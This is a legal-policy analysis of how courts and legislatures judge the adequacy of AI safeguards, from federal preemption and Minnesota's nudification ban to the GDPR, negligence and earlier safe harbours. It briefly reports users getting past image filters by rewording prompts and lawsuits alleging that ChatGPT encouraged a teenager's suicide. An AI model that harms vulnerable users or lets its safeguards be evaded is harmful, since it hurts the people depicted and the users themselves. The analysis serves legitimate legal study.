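Federal law could preempt (override) the state arrangements before a court has interpreted them. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order didn't repeal either state's law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

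In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

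The dispute was still going on in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the previous December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the differences between state laws to survive the midterm elections, but thought the new Congress might adopt a federal standard.

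Twice-yearly audits could be a stronger check than either state law if the auditors had a fixed standard to apply. If they only checked whether each company had followed its own framework, they would catch violations more often, but each company would still decide what its framework required.

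## How courts decide whether safeguards were adequate

A judge applying the frontier AI laws of California and New York mainly compares what a company did with what it promised, but under many other laws, from negligence to data protection, the judge must decide whether the company's actions were good enough.

### From a dispute to a precedent

Courts decide whether safeguards were adequate when a victim sues, when an authority takes a company to court, or when a company appeals a fine. Each side brings evidence about the safeguards, such as test results, complaint logs, competitors' practices and the price of a better filter. The AI company holds most of this material, so a victim's lawyers depend heavily on the court ordering the company to hand over documents.

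Other companies learn more from a judge's reasons than from the result. A bare finding that a filter was inadequate gives them little guidance. If the judge explains that the company knew for three months that a common phrase defeated the filter and did nothing, they can infer that three months is too long to leave such a flaw unfixed.

Which courts must follow a ruling depends on the court that made it. A US federal appeals court's rulings on federal law bind the lower federal courts in its region but are only persuasive elsewhere. A trial judge's ruling binds no other court. Juries usually give no reasons, so even a large award can leave it unclear which safeguard was missing. In the EU, a national court can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union what an EU law means. The Court's *Cybercrime* (2023), a press release on a data security case, explains that the answer also binds other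 national courts that face a similar issue.

A settlement doesn't establish whether the safeguards were adequate, because it is a contract between the two sides and no judge rules on the question. The defendant normally admits nothing, and the terms are often secret. Companies also have good reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the rulings that do exist may make safeguards look better than they are.

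### What a successful attack proves

In July 2019, the media revealed that hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published data on more than six million people. One of those people, VB, sued for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires whoever controls personal data to protect that data with "appropriate" measures. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because outsiders had carried out the attack and partly because she hadn't proved that the agency had neglected its security.

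On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court's 2023 judgment, *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), settled two points that matter for any law on safeguards.

A breach alone doesn't prove that an organisation's security measures were inappropriate. The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", which the Court took to mean that organisations must manage risks, not eliminate them. The GDPR also expects organisations to show that their measures were appropriate, and the Court reasoned that this would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach.

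Second, the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate, even when a victim is suing it for compensation. The Court thought the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effectiveness. VB, for example, could hardly have known how the tax agency configured its servers.

The Court also said that judges should first identify the risks, including how likely and severe they are, and then ask whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. Judges must examine how the organisation applied the measures and what practical effect they had, not just read its security plan. An expert's report can help, but a national rule can't require one in every case or make it conclusive. The organisation also can't escape liability merely because criminals did the damage.

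According to *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), this was the Court's first judgment specifically about those requirements. It came more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. If a judgment on Article 5(1a) of the AI Act took equally long, the first authoritative interpretation of "adequate" would come in 2032.

Suppose a user gets past an image generator's filter by rewording a prompt and makes a nude picture of a colleague. A court applying Article 5(1a) would probably accept that one such picture doesn't prove the safeguards inadequate, since "reasonable and adequate" is close in meaning to "appropriate".

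But the comparison has limits, because the GDPR's preamble refers to mitigating risks, while Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. A successful prompt is also easier to repeat than a break-in at a tax agency. If the same prompt works for someone else the next day, the victim or the authority has evidence of a reproducible failure.

The Court's method of examining evidence suits image filters. A judge would want to know whether the filter ran on every request, whether staff acted on complaints and how the product performed under attack. A consultant's certificate wouldn't be conclusive, but recent tests by an independent public authority might make another expert unnecessary.

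The Court's rule on the burden of proof is harder to apply to the AI Act. The Court derived it from three GDPR articles, one of which makes organisations responsible for demonstrating compliance. Article 5 of the AI Act has no such clause. VB was also seeking compensation, whereas an authority enforcing Article 5(1a) would be imposing a penalty. EU courts apply the presumption of innocence in comparable cases, such as those on competition fines.

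The burden of proof decides the case when the evidence is evenly balanced. For example, a provider's tests might show its filter stopping 99 of every 100 attempts, while the authority's expert finds 90, and the judge may be unable to tell which test is closer to real use. If 99 would be adequate and 90 would not, the provider loses if it has to prove adequacy and wins if the authority has to prove inadequacy.

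Victims may have ways around this difficulty. They could try a claim under the GDPR itself if the provider counts as the controller of an uploaded photograph. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question. The court must presume the same if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence the court has ordered it to produce. The company can rebut the presumption in either case. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm but not humiliation alone, so it would help only some victims of sexual deepfakes.

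### When the whole industry is careless

A provider accused of weak safeguards will often reply that its competitors do no better. American courts have had a precedent for rejecting this defense since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by the federal appeals judge Learned Hand. Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast had no working radio receivers, missed a storm warning and lost barges in the gale. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners of these tugs liable because a suitable set was cheap and an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

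Common practice is still useful evidence because it shows what is feasible, and a company that does less than its competitors will find its safeguards harder to defend. If three rival image generators refuse a request that a fourth carries out, a claimant can point to a safeguard that was plainly available. But *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't help a claimant much if no effective filter exists yet.

Hand later gave a formula for deciding how much care is enough. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. An owner is negligent, Hand reasoned, if

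B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. When a precaution would only make the accident less likely, the useful comparison is between its cost and the reduction in expected loss.

Suppose users of an image generator without filters would make 400 sexual deepfakes a year, and a court values the harm of each at €20,000. The provider can buy a basic filter that stops 90% of them and a second that stops 90% of the rest.

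| Precaution | Yearly cost | Deepfakes prevented | Harm avoided | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic filter | €2 million | 360 | €7.2 million | Yes |
| Second filter | €1.5 million | 36 | €0.72 million | No |

On these figures, a provider with only the basic filter would have taken enough care, although 40 people a year would still be victims. The answer depends heavily on the value the court puts on each victim's harm. At €50,000, the second filter would prevent €1.8 million of harm and the provider would be negligent to omit it. If that filter also blocked lawful pictures worth €500,000 to their users, its full cost would be €2 million and omitting it would be reasonable again.

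Judges rarely do this arithmetic because nobody knows most of the numbers. The formula still shows what evidence is useful: how many harmful outputs an extra measure would have stopped, how much it would have cost, and how much lawful use it would have prevented.

An EU court could not simply apply the formula to Article 5(1a). The word "reasonable" leaves some room for cost, but a provider whose filter lets through 40 forbidden pictures a year must still show that the filter "reliably" prevents them. The preamble comes close to Hand's view of custom, because measures have to match the state of the art and work in the provider's own product.

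### Whether "reasonable" is too vague to enforce

A company can also argue that an open-ended standard is so vague that punishing anyone under it is unfair. Two data security cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, show when this argument fails and when it can succeed.

Hackers broke into the computer systems of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. They took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, and the FTC estimated the resulting fraud at over $10.6 million. The FTC sued under a statute that prohibits "unfair" business practices and doesn't mention computers. The agency alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points.

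In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected Wyndham's argument that it had never had fair notice of what security the law required. Under the statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The court thought a company could tell from this test that it had to weigh the likely harm of poor security against the cost of better security, much as in Hand's formula. Borderline cases might be hard to judge, but the court thought Wyndham had little reason to be surprised after hackers had already broken in twice.

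The court found that the FTC's published complaints against other companies gave useful notice because they described the practices the FTC had objected to. It found the settlements in those cases of little use because the companies had admitted no liability and the terms dealt mainly with future conduct. Wyndham settled a few months later, so no court decided whether its security had been unreasonable.

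*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) arose after an employee of a small cancer-testing laboratory installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with details of about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. Another federal appeals court assumed that the laboratory's carelessness was unfair but struck down the order because it held LabMD to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

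The judges considered what would happen if the FTC accused LabMD of disobeying its order. The FTC's expert would say that a reasonable programme included a certain measure, LabMD's expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would resolve the dispute. A judge could punish LabMD only by adding the missing requirement to the order after the fact.

These decisions come from different courts but are compatible. A legislature can impose a general duty of reasonable care on everyone, but an authority that orders one company to change its behaviour, with penalties for disobedience, has already studied that company and can reasonably be expected to specify the changes it requires.

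The FTC changed its data security orders after losing in court. In January 2020, its consumer protection director, Andrew Smith, described the new approach, which the agency had used in seven orders the previous year. The orders required specific safeguards aimed at the failures in each case, such as staff training, access controls, encryption and prompt software updates. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence behind their conclusions, and a senior manager had to certify compliance every year.

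As in *LabMD*, an American court might find an order requiring an image generator's provider to "maintain reasonable safeguards" too vague to enforce. An order to screen every output, run a named set of attacks each month and fix confirmed failures within ten days would be much easier to enforce. *LabMD* has no authority in the EU, but the AI Office would face the same practical problem if it accepted a vague commitment from a provider and later had to prove a breach.

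### Minnesota's ban without a safeguards exemption

Minnesota chose a stricter ban on sexual deepfake tools than the EU. The Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to commerce; prohibiting access to nudification technology*, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them. To nudify means to create a realistic image or video showing an identifiable person's intimate part that the original didn't show. The penalty is up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims can sue.

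The statute has no exemption for good safeguards or for consent. If a filter stops 97 of every 100 attempts and Minnesotans make 10,000 attempts, the 300 successes could in theory cost the provider $150 million. The provider's efforts to prevent them might persuade a judge to set a lower penalty, but they wouldn't make its conduct lawful.

The only exemption covers services that require a user's "technical skill", which the statute defines as a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgement. This is presumably meant for conventional photo-editing software. A provider could argue that it also covers a heavily filtered image generator, since only an unusually skilled prompt writer can make it produce a nude image. That reading would indirectly make safeguards relevant to the exemption, but the argument would fail once somebody published a successful prompt for others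 to copy.

xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free speech theories: that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much lawful expression. xAI also objected to liability without fault for providers that prohibit nudification and enforce the prohibition.

xAI's vagueness complaint was mainly that the law doesn't adequately define "intimate parts", News From The States reported. Its example was an AI-generated picture, posted by President Trump, of himself and several officials in bathing suits. Their bare chests might count as a "breast". This dispute is about which images the law forbids. The law has no safeguards exemption, so xAI could not challenge a word like "adequate" as vague.

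In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that the law regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says. It argued that people can still make satire by other means and that the ban does not cover unrealistic pictures. But it also accepted that the ban covers a picture that uses AI to put a fully clothed person in a Speedo. Minnesota's ban may therefore cover many of the bikini images that the EU ban leaves out.

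xAI and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office drew opposite conclusions from the same safeguards. xAI reported that it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts and sent over 70,000 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, leading to 244 arrests. The Attorney General's Office treated these figures as proof that xAI could identify abuse and had still failed to stop it. The figures don't show how well the filters worked, because that depends on how many people tried to get past them and how many succeeded. The state's more useful evidence was a declaration from xAI's side that the company could selectively switch off the image-editing feature. In a negligence case, that would help show that a precaution was available.

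The rulings so far have rested on procedure. In *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026), an order of 31 July from the U.S. District Court, District of Minnesota, Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order because xAI had waited nearly three months after Minnesota's AI nudification ban was signed. He refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September for much the same reason. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes Frank's finding that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". But Frank did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

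The US Justice Department had meanwhile intervened. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that the department took no position on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law.

On 2 October, the regional federal appeals court put Minnesota's nudification ban on hold while xAI's appeal continues, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. xAI had told the court that Grok's image tool included "rigorous protections". The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have taken the free speech argument seriously, but the order gives other courts almost no guidance.

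A safeguards exemption might have made the law easier to defend. If strict scrutiny applies, the state has to show that no less restrictive law would work as well, and xAI could argue that a ban covering only providers with poor safeguards would. But an exemption for "adequate" safeguards would invite a vagueness challenge. *Wyndham* suggests that such a challenge would usually fail against an ordinary business regulation, but American courts require more precision in laws that restrict speech.

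### Lawsuits by people who were harmed

Plaintiffs can sue for negligence or product liability without a special AI law. In many American states, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. For an AI product, that alternative will often be a better safeguard.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, including its lack of age checks and of a way to exclude indecent content, but not for claims about ideas the chatbots expressed.

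At that stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The ruling therefore established that missing safeguards could make a chatbot defective, without deciding whether they had in this case. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, before any jury had considered the safeguards.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and that OpenAI had designed it without adequate protection. OpenAI answered that Raine had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

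That defence raises the same issue as a circumvented image filter. Product liability law generally expects companies to design for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The number of warnings is relevant, but a court would also need to know what ChatGPT did between them.

A Georgia state court decided whether an AI company had taken enough care in a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because it found that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. Walters also had the burden of proof, and he had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a claimant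 with a good technical expert could get a different result.

Makers of image generators now face similar suits. In August 2026, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office listed several suits filed that year over sexualised images that users allegedly made with Grok: a California class action by five children against xAI, two cases brought by families in Arkansas, and a claim by a British member of parliament. The office described the claimants' allegations, not findings about xAI's filters. It also noted that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

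xAI has also begun suing users who, it alleges, evaded Grok's blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent. A court could well hold those users responsible, and an American jury might divide the blame between them and the company. But each of these suits also puts on record xAI's own allegation that users got past its safeguards, which a victim's lawyer can quote in the next case against xAI.

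## What became of earlier exemptions and safe harbours

No court has yet decided what "reasonable and adequate" means in Article 5(1a), but courts and regulators have spent decades interpreting similar phrases in laws on diesel engines, internet piracy, sexual harassment and corporate crime. Car manufacturers eventually became almost entirely unable to use their exemption, while many employers have benefited from theirs just by having a written policy.

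### Diesel engines

In June 2007 the EU banned defeat devices, parts or software that make a car's emission controls less effective in normal driving. A manufacturer could still use one if it was needed for "protecting the engine against damage or accident" and for safe operation of the vehicle. The regulation didn't define need, damage or accident.

Manufacturers relied on this exception to justify temperature windows, the practice of programming diesel cars to recirculate less exhaust gas in cold weather. Recirculation reduces nitrogen oxide emissions by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine through a valve. Manufacturers reduced it because it leaves deposits that can clog the valve, especially in cold air.

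In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Volkswagen Caddy that an Austrian dealer sold in 2011. In 2017, Volkswagen replaced the car's original software, which was of the kind behind its 2015 emissions scandal. The new software ran exhaust gas recirculation fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. Outside those ranges, recirculation fell gradually to zero and the car exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides.

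The dealer argued that every manufacturer of diesel cars in the same emissions category used such a window, and that Germany's vehicle approval authority considered it lawful. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the authority had approved the update and left the cars' approvals in place. The German government defended the same reading before the Court. The authority that could have objected agreed with the manufacturers, so for years the exception allowed roughly what they needed.

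The Court began to narrow it in December 2020. It held that damage had to be sudden and exceptional, so a manufacturer couldn't rely on clogging or ageing, which are foreseeable in any engine. In July 2022 it set out a full test. A defeat device is lawful under the exception only if:

- it is strictly necessary to avoid an immediate risk of damage or accident to the engine;
- the risk is serious enough to create a specific hazard while someone is driving;
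- no other technical solution could avoid that risk when the authority approved the device or the car;
- it doesn't operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions.

The dealer and the German government argued that temperature windows were the state of the art when the authority approved them, and that manufacturers' costs should count in deciding "need". The Court replied that the legislature had already considered those costs when it set the emission limits, and that high research costs or expensive parts couldn't justify a defeat device.

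The state-of-the-art argument is slightly stronger for providers of image generators, because the deepfake ban makes the state of the art a factor in whether safety measures are adequate, but even for them it is not enough on its own.

EU judges are less certain to read Article 5(1a) as strictly as the diesel exception. In the diesel case, the Court relied on the principle that exceptions to a ban must be read narrowly, and added that a broader reading would make the exception apply more often than the ban. A provider could answer that Article 5(1a) contains no such exception, because missing safeguards are part of the offence. The Court's other main argument, that a reading must not defeat the law's purpose, would apply to either kind of clause.

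The Court also refused to let manufacturers comply with the law only under test conditions. Volkswagen's temperature window covered the official laboratory test but not an ordinary European winter. An image filter that blocks a published set of test prompts and little else would have much the same defect.

Even this demanding test left room for argument. Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022) reported Volkswagen's claim that the ruling confirmed its position because its windows actually began at an outside temperature of 10 °C. The dealer had put Germany's average annual temperature at 10.4 °C. If both figures are right, the air is outside the window for about half the year, and a small difference in measurement could decide whether the device operates for "most" of the year. The Court left such facts to national judges.

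The first ruling came thirteen and a half years after the EU adopted the ban, and the full test came a year and a half later. Buyers did much of the enforcement. GSMB Invest, which had bought the Caddy, wanted to cancel the purchase. EU law doesn't in principle prevent this, according to *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on three judgments of the same day. In November 2022 the Court added that authorised environmental groups must be able to challenge approvals before national courts, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate CJEU confirms that an approved environmental association is entitled to challenge*. Without that right, approvals that the German authority was willing to defend might have gone untested.

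### Internet piracy

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects internet services from paying damages for their users' copyright infringement. To qualify, a service must have "reasonably implemented" a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. It must also accommodate "standard technical measures", which are tools that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works.

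Early rulings on the first condition were fairly lenient. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a federal appeals court asked mainly whether a service had a working system for receiving complaints and a procedure for dealing with them, and whether it let copyright owners gather the information they needed.

The internet provider Cox Communications had such a procedure. Cox would warn customers who drew repeated complaints, then suspend them, and after the thirteenth complaint it would consider ending their service. But its staff often reconnected customers soon after cutting them off, and later almost stopped cutting them off. In 2018 another federal appeals court held that Cox had lost the safe harbour because it hadn't implemented the policy "in any consistent or meaningful way". Much of the evidence came from internal emails, which the music company suing Cox could obtain only through the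 lawsuit.

That ruling still counted against Cox when Sony and other music companies sued it, as Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. The companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices and argued that Cox kept repeat infringers as customers to collect their subscription fees, while disconnecting customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026).

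On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court decided that Cox wasn't liable for contributing to its customers' infringement in the first place. Such liability requires intent, which a copyright owner can prove only by showing that the company induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). Cox had done neither, since internet access has substantial lawful uses.

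Sony objected that the safe harbour would be pointless if providers weren't liable for serving known infringers. The Court answered that the statute "merely creates new defenses" (Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule would "eviscerate" the safe harbour, because providers could now ignore infringement without risk (Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*).

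Lawyers disagree about how much will change. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, providers have a substantially weaker incentive to maintain and enforce their policies. Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expected most providers to keep following the requirements as an extra layer of protection.

A provider might well keep its policy but enforce it less. Suppose that cutting off repeat infringers costs an internet provider $5 million a year in lost subscriptions, and that without the safe harbour it would expect to pay $20 million a year in damages. Enforcing the policy saves it a net $15 million a year. If a court ruling reduces the expected damages to $1 million without changing the safe harbour's wording, enforcing the policy costs it $4 million a year more than ignoring it.

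Because the Supreme Court requires intent, general-purpose services face little liability that a defence based on good safeguards could protect them from. The "sole intent" requirement in Texas's ban on sexual deepfake tools has much the same effect. The EU ban doesn't require intent from general image generators, so their providers have a much stronger reason to care about the exemption.

The condition on standard technical measures had a different problem, which was that no measure had qualified by 2020, when the US Copyright Office reviewed the 22-year-old law. To qualify, a measure must have been developed by copyright owners and service providers through broad consensus in an open process involving several industries. It must also be available on reasonable terms and impose no substantial costs on the services.

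The technology already existed in YouTube's Content ID, which had compared uploads with copyright owners' files since 2007, but that was one company's private system. Copyright owners couldn't reach a broad consensus without internet services, and the services had little reason to join a process whose success would give them a new obligation. A bill introduced in 2022 would have let federal officials choose the measures, but Congress didn't pass it.

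The EU's guidelines on marking AI output avoid this problem because providers must offer their own detection tools if there is no agreement on industry-standard ones.

### Harassment at work

In June 1998 the US Supreme Court created a defence for employers in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. It applies when a supervisor harasses an employee but takes no formal action against them, such as dismissal or demotion. The employer escapes liability if it proves both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure or otherwise avoid the harm.

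Article 5(1a) also requires both prevention and correction, but it has no equivalent to the employee's part of this defence. An employer can tell its staff where to complain, whereas someone whose photograph a stranger has put into an image generator may not know that the generator exists.

The best evidence on how judges treat employers' policies comes from Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*. They tested Edelman's theory that judges come to accept formal procedures as proof of compliance. They took every fiftieth suitable case from about 51,000 federal opinions on job discrimination issued between 1965 and 1999, 1,024 in all. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judges treated 45 kinds of policy and procedure, including grievance systems, performance reviews and rules against harassment.

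A judge "deferred" if the opinion used an employer's policy as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether the policy was adequate, or despite clear signs that it wasn't. In one of the study's examples, a New York case from 2000, the employer had a policy that a woman should report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and the policy didn't include a promise to protect her from retaliation. The court ruled for the employer because "any reasonable policy will do".

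Trial court judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the rate rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

Krieger and colleagues then estimated how each policy a judge discussed was associated with the result, controlling for factors such as the type of claim and the employee's occupation. A useful baseline for comparison is the sample average, a 43% chance that the employee would win at least part of the case.

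| How the judge treated one policy | Average number per case | Employee's chance of at least a partial win |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it without real examination | 0.40 | 20% |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 0.22 | 19% |
| Examined it and found it inadequate | 0.20 | 98% |

The percentages in the last column follow from the study's regression coefficients of −1.10, −1.19 and 4.23. Judges accepted policies without examination almost twice as often as they examined and approved them, and an unexamined policy helped an employer almost as much as an approved one. An employer therefore had little to gain in court from making a policy work, unless it expected an unusually careful judge.

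The study can't show that deference caused employers to win. Judges may have decided for the employer on other grounds and then mentioned the policy to support the decision. Two results count somewhat against this explanation. The pattern persisted in comparisons of opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. The sample also leaves out disputes that ended before a judge wrote an opinion.

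The study covers only the first year and a half after the 1998 defence, which limits what it can show about that defence. Judges were deferring to policies long before the Supreme Court told them to consider employers' reasonable care. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), an earlier article on the same opinions, found more deference in cases about intentional discrimination than in harassment cases. It also found that judges deferred most when employees had little power and when the law required judges to rule on something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives.

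The paper reviewed research on whether the policies worked but didn't measure their effects itself. Agreements with the government that set goals and timetables for hiring and promotion increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. The effective measures had results that someone outside the company could check.

### Fines for corporate crime

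Since November 1991, US sentencing guidelines have reduced the fine for a convicted organisation that had an "effective" programme to prevent and detect crime. Under the guidelines, judges multiply a base amount, which usually reflects the gain or loss from the crime, by a factor that depends on a culpability score. An organisation starts with five points, which sets the fine at one to two times the base amount. An effective programme removes three points and lowers the range to between 0.4 and 0.8 times. With a base amount of $10 million, the fine would fall from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

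The guidelines gave the word "effective" some content from the beginning. An organisation must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime and, since 2004, promote a culture of ethical conduct and obeying the law (edition reproduced in Justia's *Remedying Harm from Criminal Conduct, and Effective Compliance and Ethics Program*, 2005). The 2004 revision also made training compulsory and gave boards clearer duties. A single crime doesn't by itself prove the programme ineffective, and the EU Court later held much the same about data breaches.

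*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a report for the US Sentencing Commission, reports that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between 1992 and 2021 received the reduction.

That figure makes the standard look stricter than it was. Courts applied the fine guidelines to only 2,421 of the organisations, partly because the guidelines exclude environmental and several other offences. Nearly 90% of the organisations had no compliance programme, so judges had nothing to assess. Even among the 398 that had some kind of programme, fewer than 3% received the credit, assuming all were eligible.

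Most of the offenders also had fewer than 50 employees. In a company that small, the person who commits the crime is often the one who would run the programme. The original guidelines automatically barred the credit in many such cases, and the Commission relaxed this rule in 2004 and 2010.

Other companies could learn almost nothing from the 11 successful cases. The court reports didn't fully describe the programmes, so Grilli and colleagues couldn't explain how those programmes had met the definition. If defining "effective" had been left to judges, the word would still have almost no settled meaning after 30 years.

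Other agencies adopted the definition for their own purposes. In 1998 the health department's inspector general began using it for model compliance programmes in different parts of the health care industry. In 1999 the Department of Justice told prosecutors to consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, and in 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission took a similar approach to enforcement.

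A sentencing credit that almost no company received could still help spread compliance programmes, largely because companies care far more about avoiding prosecution than about a reduced sentence after conviction. When a prosecutor decides not to file charges because of a company's programme, the case never appears in the sentencing figures. Under guidance the Department of Justice first wrote in 2017, prosecutors consider whether a programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith, and whether it works in practice. They can judge only the design by reading the company's policies.

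The evidence that programmes spread is stronger than the evidence that they reduced crime. Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective programme may contribute to prosecutions, but they have no comparison group of companies that weren't convicted. In 2021, for the first time, more than half of the sentenced organisations had a programme. The most likely explanation is that programmes had become common, including among companies that still committed crimes.

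### Defences tied to named frameworks

A legislature can avoid defining "effective" or "reasonable" by referring to a document that somebody else maintains. Ohio did this in a cybersecurity law that took effect in November 2018. A business sued over a data breach can defend itself against negligence and similar claims if it had a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version, so the defence stays fairly current without new legislation. The law expressly sets no minimum standard, so a business that ignores every framework doesn't violate it.

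In eight years, no court has decided a prominent case on the basis of the Ohio defence. Perhaps the defence discourages lawsuits, companies settle before relying on it, or few companies think about it. The second explanation seems especially plausible because proving reasonable conformity requires documents and experts, and a company must pay for these before it knows whether the defence will succeed.

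Texas's AI law, TRAIGA, has applied only since January 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on its defence. Besides the route through a NIST-based programme, the defence protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, which gives companies a useful incentive to look for failures. But the Attorney General must give companies 60 days to cure a violation before suing, so a company with a fixable problem may never need the defence.

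Colorado's 2024 AI law included a similar defence, but the state repealed the law in May 2026, a few weeks before it was due to take effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset AI Regulation* (2026). The law would have required reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. A company that found and corrected a violation could have defended itself if it followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

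The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mostly requires disclosure. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences such a decision, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and keep records for three years. They must also offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the relevant evidence, have the authority to change the decision, and not simply accept the system's output.

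Following a framework is no longer a legal defence in Colorado, the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) notes. Until 2030, however, the Attorney General must give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to cure a violation before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

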